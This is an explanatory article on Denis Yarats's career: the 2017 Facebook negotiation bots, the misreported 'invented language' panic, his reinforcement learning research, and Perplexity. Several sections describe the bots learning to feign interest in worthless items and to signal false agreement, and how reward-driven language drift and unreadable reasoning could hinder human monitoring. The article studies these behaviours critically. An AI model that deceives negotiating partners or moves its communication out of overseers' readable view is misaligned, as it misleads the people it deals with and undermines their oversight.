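# Denis Yarats: the 2017 Facebook negotiation bots, reinforcement learning research and Perplexity

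## Yarats at Facebook and how the negotiation bots worked, to June 2017

Denis Yarats is a computer scientist and the chief technology officer of Perplexity, an AI search company. He founded it in 2022 with Aravind Srinivas, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski, Fortune (2023) reported. He was born in 1987 in Gomel, in what is now Belarus, studied applied mathematics in Minsk, and worked on Yandex's maps in Moscow before moving to the United States. According to The Org's career profile *Denis Yarats*, he worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing from November 2011 to September 2013 and then on machine learning at the question-and-answer site Quora. Yarats recalled in Unusual Ventures' *Perplexity's product-market fit journey* (2024) that Ho was a colleague at Quora. In June 2016 he became a research scientist at Facebook AI Research (FAIR). A year later he and four others published a paper on chatbots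 that negotiate, which the press soon turned into a story about an AI that had invented its own language.

### Imitation, reward and self-play

A bot of this kind is a neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers, and in supervised learning it does so to make the network imitate examples. The researchers feed the network the start of a dialogue between two people, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the word the person actually wrote becomes more probable. After enough dialogues the network produces plausible conversation. However, the procedure doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so if the people in the examples accept poor offers, the network learns to accept them too.

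Reinforcement learning works from a score instead. The network acts, the environment returns a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes actions that led to high rewards more probable and those that led to low rewards less probable. This can produce strategies that no person demonstrated, along with any other behaviour that happens to raise the reward. Training takes a great many attempts, and people are too slow and too expensive to supply thousands of practice games, so researchers often have the model practise against another model, which they call self-play. The bot gets better at beating that partner, so whether its skill carries over to people depends on how closely the partner resembles them.

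Yarats's other paper from that spring, on which he was fourth of five authors, used supervised learning alone. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) applied convolutional networks to machine translation, where recurrent networks were standard. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, so each step has to wait for the one before. A convolutional network works on short overlapping windows of words and can process the whole source sentence at once, which suits graphics chips far better, as Facebook explained in its post on the work. On BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, the new system beat Google's by 0.5 points for English to German and about 1.6 for English to French. It ran 9.3 to 21.3 times as fast on graphics chips. The lower figure is the fairer comparison, because the higher one came from a newer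 chip than Google's team had used.

### Books, hats and balls

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats, Yann Dauphin, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra wanted a conversation task with a measurable result. Negotiation appealed to them because the two sides have partly opposed interests but still need each other. In the slides for a talk, *Deal of No Deal?* [sic], Lewis placed it between full cooperation and zero-sum play, and listed bluffing and deceit among the skills it draws on. Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017 in a blog post that *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) attributed to Lewis and Batra. The paper appeared at a language-processing conference in Copenhagen that September.

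Two players see the same small pool of books, hats and balls and have to divide it by exchanging typed messages. Each player has a value for each type of item, set so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to that player. Neither can see the other's values, so each has to work them out from what the other asks for. The researchers chose the values so that the two players could never both score 10 in the same game. In one game from the paper, the pool held one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 3 points to the human, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The book was worth 6 points to the bot, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. They agreed that the bot would get the book and the hat, for 10 points, and the human would get the balls, for 6.

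When one player signals that they have a deal, each separately states the split. Both score zero if their statements conflict, if they walk away, or if they fail to agree within ten rounds.

The group paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play the game against each other and collected 5,808 dialogues for the bots to imitate. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. The pairs reached agreement in 80.1% of games, and the average score was 6.0.

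### The network that imitates

The bot was a recurrent network, the type that the translation paper set out to replace. It takes in six numbers, the count of each item and its value to the bot, and then reads the dialogue word by word as one continuous string, with a marker before each turn to show whose turn it is. Every human dialogue served as two training examples, one from each player's side. The network learned to predict the words of both speakers, its partner's as well as its own, and this turned out to be useful later, because such a network can play out both halves of an imaginary conversation. Another component reads the finished dialogue and predicts the split. Training minimises a quantity with two terms:

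loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, g) − α Σ log p(oⱼ | x₁ … x_T, g)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, T is the length of the dialogue, g stands for the six numbers, oⱼ is one part of the final split, and α sets how much the split counts relative to the words. Each term shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to what the people wrote and chose.

Most earlier dialogue systems for practical tasks needed annotators to label the meaning of each turn ("food type: burger", "price: expensive"), and those labels were costly and specific to one task. The only data for the Facebook bots were the raw messages and the final deals.

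A model trained only to imitate people negotiated poorly. In Lewis's examples, a partner says it will take everything and the model replies that this sounds good. People very often agree in these dialogues, so a model that samples likely replies will agree a lot.

### Training for points

The researchers then took the imitation model and trained a copy of it further by reinforcement learning, with another copy, its parameters frozen, as the partner. The pair played a full game and the learning copy received its score, r. The update rule was REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It gives every word that the bot produced a credit:

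R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

The term μ is the running average of past scores, and γ is a number below 1 that gives more weight to words near the end of the game. The procedure then raises or lowers the probability of each word in proportion to its credit. If the running average is 6 and the bot earns 9, every word it produced becomes somewhat more probable in that context, including the useless ones. If it earns 3, every word becomes less probable. Because a whole conversation yields a single score, it takes many games to distinguish the words that helped from those that were merely present.

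The researchers used two methods to keep the messages in English. They kept the partner model fixed, because when both models learned, their messages drifted away from human language. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, still rose slightly on unseen human dialogues, from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis described the result as a much more aggressive negotiator that was sensitive to its training settings.

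### Looking ahead with rollouts

The paper's main technical novelty was a new way for the bot to choose its messages, which needed no extra training. The bot generates 10 candidate messages rather than just sending a likely one. For each candidate, it simulates 5 complete endings of the conversation, called rollouts, writing both sides' lines and using its deal predictor to estimate what each ending would be worth. It averages the estimates and sends the candidate with the highest expected reward. Go programs such as AlphaGo had used a similar idea, but it is harder to apply to language because there are vastly more possible messages than possible moves, so the bot considers only a short list.

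In an example from Lewis's slides, the partner proposes that the bot take one book and leave the rest. One candidate reply accepts with thanks, and its simulated endings are worth 2 points each. Another refuses and demands all three hats. In one simulated ending the partner gives in and the bot gets 9 points; in another the partner offers two hats and the bot gets 6. The average is 7.5, so the bot sends the refusal.

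The estimate is only as good as the simulated partner, and the simulated partner is the imitation model, with its habit of saying yes.

### Results against people

Lewis and colleagues compared four systems. Against the imitation model, average scores were 5.4 for imitation alone, 7.1 with reinforcement learning added, 7.3 with rollouts added and 8.3 with both. The systems ranked differently against people. The first two columns of figures below count failed deals as zero.

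| System | Bot's average | Human partner's average | Bot's average when a deal closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone had an average score of 4.3, lower than the 4.7 for imitation alone. It got slightly better terms when it closed a deal, but it closed fewer deals. Rollouts alone had the highest average, 5.2. The system that combined reinforcement learning and rollouts was the only one to outscore its human partners, by 4.6 to 4.2, but it reached a deal in only 57.2% of its negotiations, compared with about three quarters for imitation alone.

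The paper's explanation is convincing. Games between people and the combined bot lasted 7.2 turns on average, against 5.3 for the imitation bot, and much of the extra length came from the goal-driven bots' tendency to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. That works on a simulated partner that eventually gives in, but people often preferred zero points to conceding to a partner who would not compromise. Neither the practice games nor the rollouts captured this well.

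Facebook's announcement described the result more favourably, saying its best agent's performance "matched that of human negotiators" because it got better deals than its partner about as often as worse ones. That is a fair comparison with the bot's human partners, but the result looks weaker when compared with games between two people. Those pairs averaged 6.0 points, so if that average also counts failed deals as zero, the combined bot and its human partners both did worse on average than people playing each other. The announcement also reported that most people did not realise they were talking to a bot, which is decent evidence of fluency in a very narrow domain. Some of that fluency came from repeating the training data, where 76% of the imitation model's self-play messages appeared word for word.

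Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) later tested much stronger language models on the game in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They had the models play versions of it against themselves, then trained them on a filtered selection of those games. Scores rose 14- to 17-fold in self-play and 2.5- to 6-fold with human partners, so a large part of the gain carried over this time, though again less than self-play alone would suggest.

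### "Learnt to deceive"

Lewis and colleagues reported numerous cases in which a bot feigned interest in an item worth nothing to it and later "compromised" by giving that item up. They spent only a few lines of the paper on this finding, which later writers on AI risk picked up. They printed one example, from a game played by the combined system.

The bot and the human had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the bot, and the other items were worth nothing to it. For the human, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The bot first offered the ball in return for everything else, which would have left the human with 2 points. The human refused, writing that the ball "is not going to give me anything", which was untrue, or at least an exaggeration. The bot then asked for the hats and offered the rest, and the human accepted. The bot scored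 10 and the human 6. The bot lost no points by giving up the four books, but to the human it looked like a real concession.

The five authors wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They meant that nobody had written a bluffing rule and that the behaviour appeared in systems trained and run to score points. They went somewhat further by describing deceit as a complex skill that requires hypothesising about another's beliefs and that children learn relatively late. Lewis's slides use the more guarded phrase "apparently deliberately deceptive". The authors made the claim jointly, and nothing in the paper suggests that it was Yarats's in particular.

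The bots could also have acquired the tactic "without explicit design" by imitating people. Facebook noted in its announcement that people use it regularly, so the human dialogues very probably contained it. The pursuit of reward could then have made it more frequent. Testing this would require a count of how often each of the four systems asked for worthless items, which the authors did not give.

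The point values in the printed game make the bot's intent even harder to infer. The books were worth nothing to the bot, so its opening demand would have earned 10 points if the human had accepted, the same as a request for only the two hats. Perhaps the larger demand scored better in the simulated endings because it left the bot something to give away. Or perhaps "everything else" was a stock phrase from the human data, and the simulated partner accepted it as it did most things. The dialogue fits both explanations. The simulations behind that opening message would help to decide between them, as would comparing the bot's openings when the books had value and when they had none.

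The same bot often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. The authors classed this as a linguistic error. They suggested that in the human data such openings tend to come at the end of a game, when partners rarely go on bargaining, so the training and the rollouts favoured them as a way to get an offer accepted. A reader could just as easily class the habit as deception, since it is a false signal of agreement that helps to win a deal.

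One way around the problem is to define deception without intent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) used a definition from the study of animal signals, in which deception occurs when a receiver registers something false from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller. The benefit condition is meant to separate deception from error. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) defined deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and explicitly did not require the system to have beliefs or goals. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also defines deception by its effects. Park and colleagues listed the Facebook bot among their examples, but they described the AI as having a "deceptive plan" to feign interest so that it could later pretend to compromise. Their definition does not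 require a plan, and the 2017 evidence does not support the claim that the bot had one.

Critics of more recent deception research have asked for evidence of the kind missing here. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers collected striking anecdotes and seldom asked whether a more mundane process might have produced them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that claims about behaviour, its effects and its internal causes each need their own support. The bargaining game provides good evidence about behaviour, since the private values are on record and anyone can check that the bot demanded books it had no use for. The evidence about effects is thinner, because the human may have believed that the bot wanted the books,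 or may simply have preferred 6 points to none. The researchers did not test for internal causes, and a bot that picks messages by their expected score could have produced this whole exchange without representing what the human believed.

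## The "AI invented its own language" story and its correction, from June 2017

The press story grew out of a passing remark in the negotiation paper. Lewis and colleagues wrote that they had frozen the practice partner because updating both bots "led to divergence from human language". Researchers call this language drift. When training rewards only the outcome of a conversation, a model's messages can move away from anything a person would write.

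### Why the messages drift

Both bots start self-play as copies of the imitation model, so both write English. Their scores depend only on the final deal, not on grammar or the normal meanings of words. If one bot happens to write "hat hat me" where a person would write "I want both hats", and it gets the hats, the training update makes it more likely to write that string again. If the deal was also good for the other bot, its own update makes it more likely to respond to the string in the same way. The string then works slightly more reliably in the next game, and after thousands of games the bots can share habits that no outsider can follow. English has no advantage over any other string that both bots interpret the same way, and because both keep changing, neither keeps the other's language close to human usage.

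A frozen partner gives the learning bot some incentive to keep using human language. The partner has learned only from human dialogues, so a message it cannot interpret will usually lower the learning bot's score. But Yarats and Lewis (2017) pointed out in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* that a bot can also earn a high reward by finding meaningless strings that its partner never saw in training. Drifted text therefore need not be a language. It may be a shared code or a trick that exploits a weakness in the other network, and some of it may be padding that happened to appear in winning games.

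### Bob and Alice

The Atlantic printed a sample of the bots' conversation on 20 June 2017, in an article that Nextgov republished in full as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). A bot called Bob writes "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. Alice replies "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times. They exchange twelve messages like this, and Alice's hardly change.

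Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, suggested to Fast Company that repetition might stand for quantity. If he said "the" five times, a listener could take it to mean that he wanted five copies of an item. Batra made up this example and wasn't decoding the transcript, but others did interpret the bots' lines. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) gave "I'll have three, and you have everything else" as the meaning of one of Bob's lines. Quartz speculated that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange".

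Testing any of these readings would require the items in that game, their values and the final split, but the transcript came without them. Alice's messages don't fit a literal count well, because each repeats "to me" seven or eight times and the pools in the paper held five to seven items in total. A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes ended in a deal, so the strings may have carried some information.

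Many articles also explained the drift as a search for efficiency. Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, wrote that the bots received points for efficiency, but their points actually came from the items they won. The transcript doesn't look efficient either, since Alice's messages run to about 20 words, more than twice the human average.

The linguist Mark Liberman was willing to call the output a language in the loose sense of "machine language". But in the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, he doubted that it had the word, phrase and sentence structures of a human language, and predicted it would leave no descendants.

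### From a disclosed detail to a panic

Facebook disclosed the drift and the remedy on 14 June, the day it announced the research. The idea of a private language also came from Facebook, which wrote in its blog post that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". The paper mentioned only divergence. By 16 June, Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic had picked out what she called "a buried line" in the report, as Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) noted. LaFrance wondered about the future of language, but she correctly reported that the researchers had adjusted their model so that people could follow the bots.

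On 14 July, Fast Company's design site published an article by Mark Wilson under the headline "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" Wilson had interviewed Batra and Mike Lewis, and he correctly reported that Facebook made the change because it wanted bots that could talk to people. The article's summary line, as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, left out that reason and read "Then they stopped it". Wilson also described the missing reward for English as a programming mistake and called the set-up a "generative adversarial network", which is a different technique in which one network produces imitations and another learns to tell them from real data.

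A public argument between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg then made the subject topical. According to a timeline by the Indian fact-checkers at BOOM, Musk called AI a "fundamental existential risk" on 15 July, Zuckerberg called such warnings "pretty irresponsible" on 24 July, and Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's knowledge of the subject was limited.

By 28 July, "stopped" had become "shut down" in the headline of Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language*. By the same date, EEJournal (2017) had published a three-sentence teaser linking to that article, which said the researchers shut the system down because "it prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". Lewis had given Fast Company a quite different reason. EEJournal may have attributed to the researchers a worry of Digital Journal's writer, who had speculated about whether such languages could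 help machines overrule their operators.

From there the story spread as outlets copied one another. Thubron, in *Facebook shuts down AI system after it invents own language*, cited Digital Journal and opened with the Musk quarrel, though its last line gave the correct reason. BOOM traced another chain of copies from the website Inquisitr on 29 July to Tech Times on 30 July, then to the news agency IANS and much of the Indian press. IANS added the false claim that the incident happened a few days after the two billionaires had argued, when Facebook had described it more than a month earlier.

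The technology site BGR ran the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language", which Quartz quoted. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook shuts down AI that made up its own stupid-sounding language* (2017) credited the "pulled the plug" account to Fast Company. In The Sun, robotics professor Kevin Warwick warned that similar behaviour in military bots "could be lethal", and IBTimes' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* repeated his remark. On 1 August several British papers ran versions of the story, and the BBC published a rebuttal, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017).

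### What the researchers replied

Batra returned from a conference to find his feeds full of what he called "apocalyptic doomsday" articles, and he responded on Facebook on 31 July. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* reproduced the opening of his post. BOOM reported that he called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" because it equated changing an experiment's parameters with shutting down an AI. He wrote that agents that invent languages might alarm people outside the field, but that they were the subject of "a well-established sub-field of AI" with decades of publications.

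Lewis gave Snopes the fullest account. In some early experiments the team had rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal, and after thousands of conversations the bots were using words in ways people wouldn't. "There was no panic", he said, and the project had not ended. The team had stopped those particular experiments and used known techniques to keep the bots to English. The team had shut down AI only in the sense that any researcher does when stopping a job on a machine.

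Wilson agreed when BOOM asked him. He believed Facebook had reprogrammed the system, and added, "Do you shut it down for a moment to do so? I mean, probably?"

Batra and Lewis had an interest in playing down the story, but the evidence supports their account. Their paper described the drift and the remedies six weeks before the panic. It also cited two earlier papers from 2017 in which agents invented languages, one by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel of OpenAI. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student then interning at OpenAI, called it a "very general phenomenon" in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Yarats and Lewis also published a follow-up on the same game that December, which makes it unlikely that Facebook had closed the project out of fear.

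The bots did stop writing normal English, people could not readily follow them, and the researchers did end those runs. But the claims that this surprised the researchers, frightened them or forced them to shut down a dangerous system were false.

Some of the corrections introduced new errors. The Register attributed the gibberish to a software bug, but the program had done what it was rewarded for doing. The Independent's article originally began "Facebook has shut down two artificial intelligences", and Kirkpatrick (2017) preserves that sentence. The newspaper later changed it to say that Facebook had abandoned an experiment, and added a note that fear was not the reason. But the headline is still *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017). USA Today fact-checked the claim again in 2021.

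The public replies came from Batra and Lewis, and no comment by Yarats appears in any of this coverage.

The headlines also left out the paper's report that the bots had learned to feign interest in worthless items. The Independent mentioned it near the end of its article. Quartz suggested that a bot that had learned to lie in plain English was perhaps the more concerning news.

In February 2026 the story came back when AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, seemed to be discussing private channels. Batra told Kahn that people kept wanting to "ascribe intentionality and agency" to things with mechanistic explanations. Kahn pointed out that, unlike the 2017 bots, the Moltbook agents ran on models that were no longer learning, so they were probably imitating science fiction and Reddit posts. But he thought it quite likely that agents which kept learning by reinforcement while working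 together would develop codes that people would struggle to monitor. This version of the 2017 worry is reasonable and doesn't assume that any bot is hiding something.

### Separating what to say from how to say it

Yarats and Lewis addressed the cause of the drift in a follow-up paper at the 2018 ICML machine-learning conference. In the 2017 bot, the same parameters determined both what to offer and how to phrase it, so an update intended to improve the bargaining also disturbed the wording. In the new design, one part of the model selects the meaning of the next message and another generates the words.

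The design first needs a way to represent meaning without human labels. For each pool of items, the network has 50 codes and assigns one to every message in the human dialogues. It is trained to predict the next message and the likely deal from the codes alone. For each message, the training procedure tries all 50 codes, keeps the one that best predicts what follows, and trains the network to choose that code in future. Because the network never has to reproduce the message itself, the code doesn't need to record the wording. Two phrasings of the same offer tend to lead to similar replies and deals, so they tend to get the same code.

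In one scenario with two books, a hat and two balls, a single code covered both "i want the hat" and a longer message that asked for the hat and offered everything else. A comparison method without this preparatory step grouped a message demanding the hat with one giving it away.

Once the codes exist, the writer learns to turn a code and the conversation so far into a message. It doesn't see the player's values, so it has to rely on the code to know what to offer. The planner does see the values and learns to predict which code a person would have used. Together they give the probability of a message x:

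p(x | v, h) = Σ_z p_writer(x | z, h) × p_planner(z | v, h)

Here h is the conversation so far, v is the items and their values to the player, and z is one of the codes. Reinforcement learning then changes only the planner. A bad result can make the bot less likely to ask for the hat but cannot change how the bot words the request.

In self-play, reinforcement learning on all the parameters produced high scores but poor language, while training only the planner raised scores and kept the text close to human dialogue. The new bot repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for a version trained with interleaved supervised updates, as in 2017.

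The codes also improved rollouts. The 2017 bot's candidate messages were often paraphrases of one another, so it had few distinct offers to compare. The new bot picked distinct codes first, which gave it different offers to compare, and its average score against an opponent without rollouts rose from 7.81 to 8.41.

Yarats and Lewis then ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, in which people rated their partner's language from 1 to 5. The older design in this table is a carefully tuned word-by-word network similar to the 2017 bot.

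| System | Score against people | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| New design | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Older design with reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| New design with reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Older design with rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| New design with rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Human | 6.64 | 3.85 |

The new design did better on both measures in every pairing, but the margins are small and the paper gives no error ranges. Rollouts helped far more than reinforcement learning. The retuned older design also scored much better than the 2017 bots, so these figures are best compared with one another and not with the earlier results.

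Bots using rollouts still changed the terms of an agreement while appearing to restate it. The new design also contradicted itself within a message more often than a comparison model without codes, 23 times versus 11 in 1,000 dialogues.

A fixed writer keeps the sentences readable, but two planners that learn together could in principle still come to use "i want the hat" to mean something else. The experiments did not test for this.

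### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1

A similar problem appeared years later in the reasoning of large language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and correctly formatted output. R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

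The incentive is much the same as in the bargaining game, since a correct answer earns the same reward whatever language the steps are in. The model only has to be able to continue from its own notes, and there is no partner who has to understand them.

For R1 itself, which Perplexity later modified and released as R1 1776, DeepSeek supplemented the reward for accuracy with one for language consistency, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This is close to the reward for sticking to English that Batra had identified as missing in 2017. DeepSeek reported that the added reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but used it because it made the reasoning easier to read. The reward measures only which language the words belong to, so it doesn't ensure that they mean what a reader would take them to mean.

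## Reinforcement learning research and the founding of Perplexity, 2019 to 2023

After the second negotiation paper, Yarats moved from dialogue towards control. In a 2019 paper, Hengyuan Hu, Yarats and three colleagues applied the split between planning and execution to a strategy game. One network wrote instructions in English and another carried them out, after training on 76,000 pairs of instructions and moves from human players. Most of his later papers concern simulated robots. By then he was a doctoral student at New York University (NYU) while still working at FAIR. On his NYU page, he names Rob Fergus and Lerrel Pinto as his university advisers and says he aims to make reinforcement learning practical, partly by improving sample efficiency, so that a system needs less experience to reach a given performance.

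### Learning to move from camera images

A common test in this field is the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with tasks to perform. In one task, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Five numbers describe the situation exactly: the cart's position, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the speeds of the cart and pole. In the camera version, the network instead receives three consecutive colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers in total. It receives more than one image because a single image doesn't show speed.

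The images contain nearly the same information, but to extract it the network must learn which pixels belong to the pole while also learning how to move the cart, with only the reward as a training signal. The reward is a poor signal for learning vision, because a low score can result from either a misjudged angle or a wrong push.

The learning targets add to the difficulty. Yarats's first papers on the problem used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with two parts. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Apart from a small bonus for varied behaviour, the critic's target is:

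y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. One of the two terms in this target is the critic's own estimate. Early in training that estimate is nearly useless, and its errors feed back into the layers that are meant to be learning to interpret images.

SAC-AE, which Yarats, Amy Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019), gave those layers a second source of guidance. An encoder compresses the images into 50 numbers, and a decoder tries to redraw the images from them. The training procedure minimises

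‖o − g(z)‖² + λ₁‖z‖² + λ₂‖θ‖²

where o is the image, z the 50 numbers, g the decoder and θ its parameters. The first term is the redrawing error and the other two keep the numbers small. Every image now teaches the encoder something, even when the reward is zero.

Earlier attempts to train everything together with reconstruction had been unstable, and the group traced this to two causes. A popular type of autoencoder adds random noise to its codes, so they used a version without noise. The actor's updates also kept changing the encoder that the critic relied on, so they let only the critic and the reconstruction error change it. The method worked on all six tasks they tried. Its weakness is that the reconstruction error counts every pixel equally, so a large patch of floor can matter more than the small ball the robot has to catch.

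### Shifting the picture

DrQ, short for "data-regularized Q", dropped the decoder. Yarats, Ilya Kostrikov and Fergus presented it in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020). They attributed the problem to overfitting, since SAC reuses stored experience many times and a large network can memorise those particular images rather than learn what they have in common. Kostrikov's thesis abstract, in NYU's *Theses & Reports*, describes the same problem and presents the remedy as a simple one borrowed from computer vision.

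DrQ addresses this by shifting each image slightly. It adds a border of 4 pixels to every side and cuts out a random 84-by-84 window, which allows 81 positions. The shift changes most of the pixel values but rarely changes which action is best, so a network that has learned to find the pole does better than one that has memorised exact pixels.

DrQ also averages over shifted copies when it computes the critic's target:

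y = r + γ × (1/K) Σₖ Q(shiftₖ(s′), a′ₖ)

The critic then learns to match y on M shifted copies of the current image. The authors set both K and M to 2. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic values two shifted copies of the next image at 10 and 14. Their average is 12, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. With only one copy, the target would be either 10.9 or 14.86, depending on an irrelevant shift. If the critic values two copies of the current image at 12 and 13, training pulls both estimates towards 12.88 and so towards each other.

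In the paper's comparison on the pole task, SAC-AE scored about 280 out of 1,000 after 100,000 steps, DrQ about 760, and SAC with the exact positions about 810. DrQ removed most of the penalty for using a camera, at least on this task, and the change took only a few lines of code. But training on small shifts doesn't prepare a robot for a new background or different lighting, and other distortions, such as flipping the image, can change the correct action. A paper by Roberta Raileanu, Yarats and colleagues addressed part of this problem by choosing the distortion automatically for each game.

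DrQ-v2 (2021) replaced SAC with a simpler algorithm and was the first model-free method to learn from images how to make a simulated humanoid walk.

### Exploring without a task

All of these systems still had to learn each new task from scratch. In his next papers, Yarats studied whether a robot could learn particular tasks faster if it first explored without a task.

Proto-RL (2021) replaces the task reward with a reward for novelty. It measures novelty on encoded images, because two very different postures can share most of their pixels in the raw ones. It learns the encoder together with 512 prototypes, which are reference points among the encoded images. The network learns to predict from one image which prototypes the next will resemble, and a balancing step stops it from assigning every image to the same few. The prototypes spread out over the images collected so far. To score a new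 image, the program picks a past image near each prototype and measures the distance from the new image to its third-nearest neighbour in that set. If the robot is lying on the floor as usual, the distance and the reward are small. The first time it gets one leg under itself, both are large, and training makes the movements that led there more likely.

Other groups developed their own versions of curiosity and tested them in different ways. Michael Laskin, Yarats and colleagues built a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB, 2021), with eight methods and twelve tasks for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each method explored for up to 2 million steps without a task reward and then had 100,000 steps to learn a task. The methods made progress, but none solved the benchmark or was best on every task. Longer exploration didn't reliably help,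 although the approach is supposed to improve with more experience. A robot can keep finding new ways to move, but few of them may be useful for walking. The following year Laskin, Yarats and colleagues proposed another method, CIC, and reported about 1.2 times the score of the next-best exploration method.

ExORL (2022), which Yarats led jointly with David Brandfonbrener, kept only the recordings from such exploration, not the system that had explored. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new. Ordinary algorithms tend to fail at this. If the recordings show only a robot walking well, the critic has no evidence about other actions and may greatly overrate some of them. The actor then chooses those actions, and no new experience corrects the mistake. Researchers had developed special algorithms to address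 this by keeping the actor close to the recorded behaviour.

ExORL changed the data instead. A robot explored without a task, and the researchers then calculated the reward each recorded moment would have earned for walking, running or some other task. On these varied recordings, an ordinary algorithm, TD3, matched or beat the specialized ones, because the data included bad actions too. The method depends on calculating rewards afterwards, which is easy in a simulator that records every position but harder for a real robot with only a camera.

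Small random shifts became a routine part of learning from images. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) extended the preference for ordinary algorithms and showed that existing methods, with a few small but important changes, could use old recordings while also collecting new experience. Kostrikov was one of its four authors. Robotics laboratories have since moved largely to big models that they first train on images, text and human demonstrations, so a robot seldom has to learn to see from its rewards alone.

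### Two papers, two days apart

Yarats told Unusual Ventures that he and Aravind Srinivas, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had independently published "the same research results" in 2020. His interviewer recalled that Yarats had been two days ahead. Yarats didn't name the papers, but the dates identify them as DrQ, which appeared online on 28 April 2020, and *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (RAD), which appeared on 30 April. Laskin was RAD's first author and Srinivas its last.

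Like DrQ, RAD trained a standard algorithm on altered images and found that small changes of position helped most, but it didn't average the critic's estimates over several copies. The similarity is not very surprising, because earlier that month Laskin, Srinivas and their adviser Pieter Abbeel had published CURL, which used randomly cropped images in a more complicated method, and the DrQ paper compared its method with CURL.

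NYU's *From Research to Real-World Impact* tells the same story but wrongly describes Yarats's paper as one on "reinforcement learning from human feedback". In that technique, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and a reward learned from their judgements trains the model. ChatGPT made the technique famous, which may explain the mix-up. In DrQ and RAD, the simulator or game calculated the reward without human ratings. Yarats's list of publications contains no paper on human feedback.

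The two men began talking, and Yarats spent time at Berkeley with Srinivas and Abbeel. Abbeel chaired the committee for Srinivas's thesis, which the university lists under his full surname as Lakshminarayanan (2021), *Representation Learning for Perception and Control*. The collaboration is only partly visible in Yarats's publications. Abbeel and Laskin are co-authors of URLB and ExORL, but Srinivas is not a co-author of any of the papers Yarats lists.

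### Did Yarats finish his doctorate?

Published accounts differ on whether Yarats completed his doctorate. The student newspaper Washington Square News, which interviewed him, reported that he left his doctoral programme early, after four years at NYU, to start Perplexity. Data Council's speaker profile lists "a PhD in AI from NYU".

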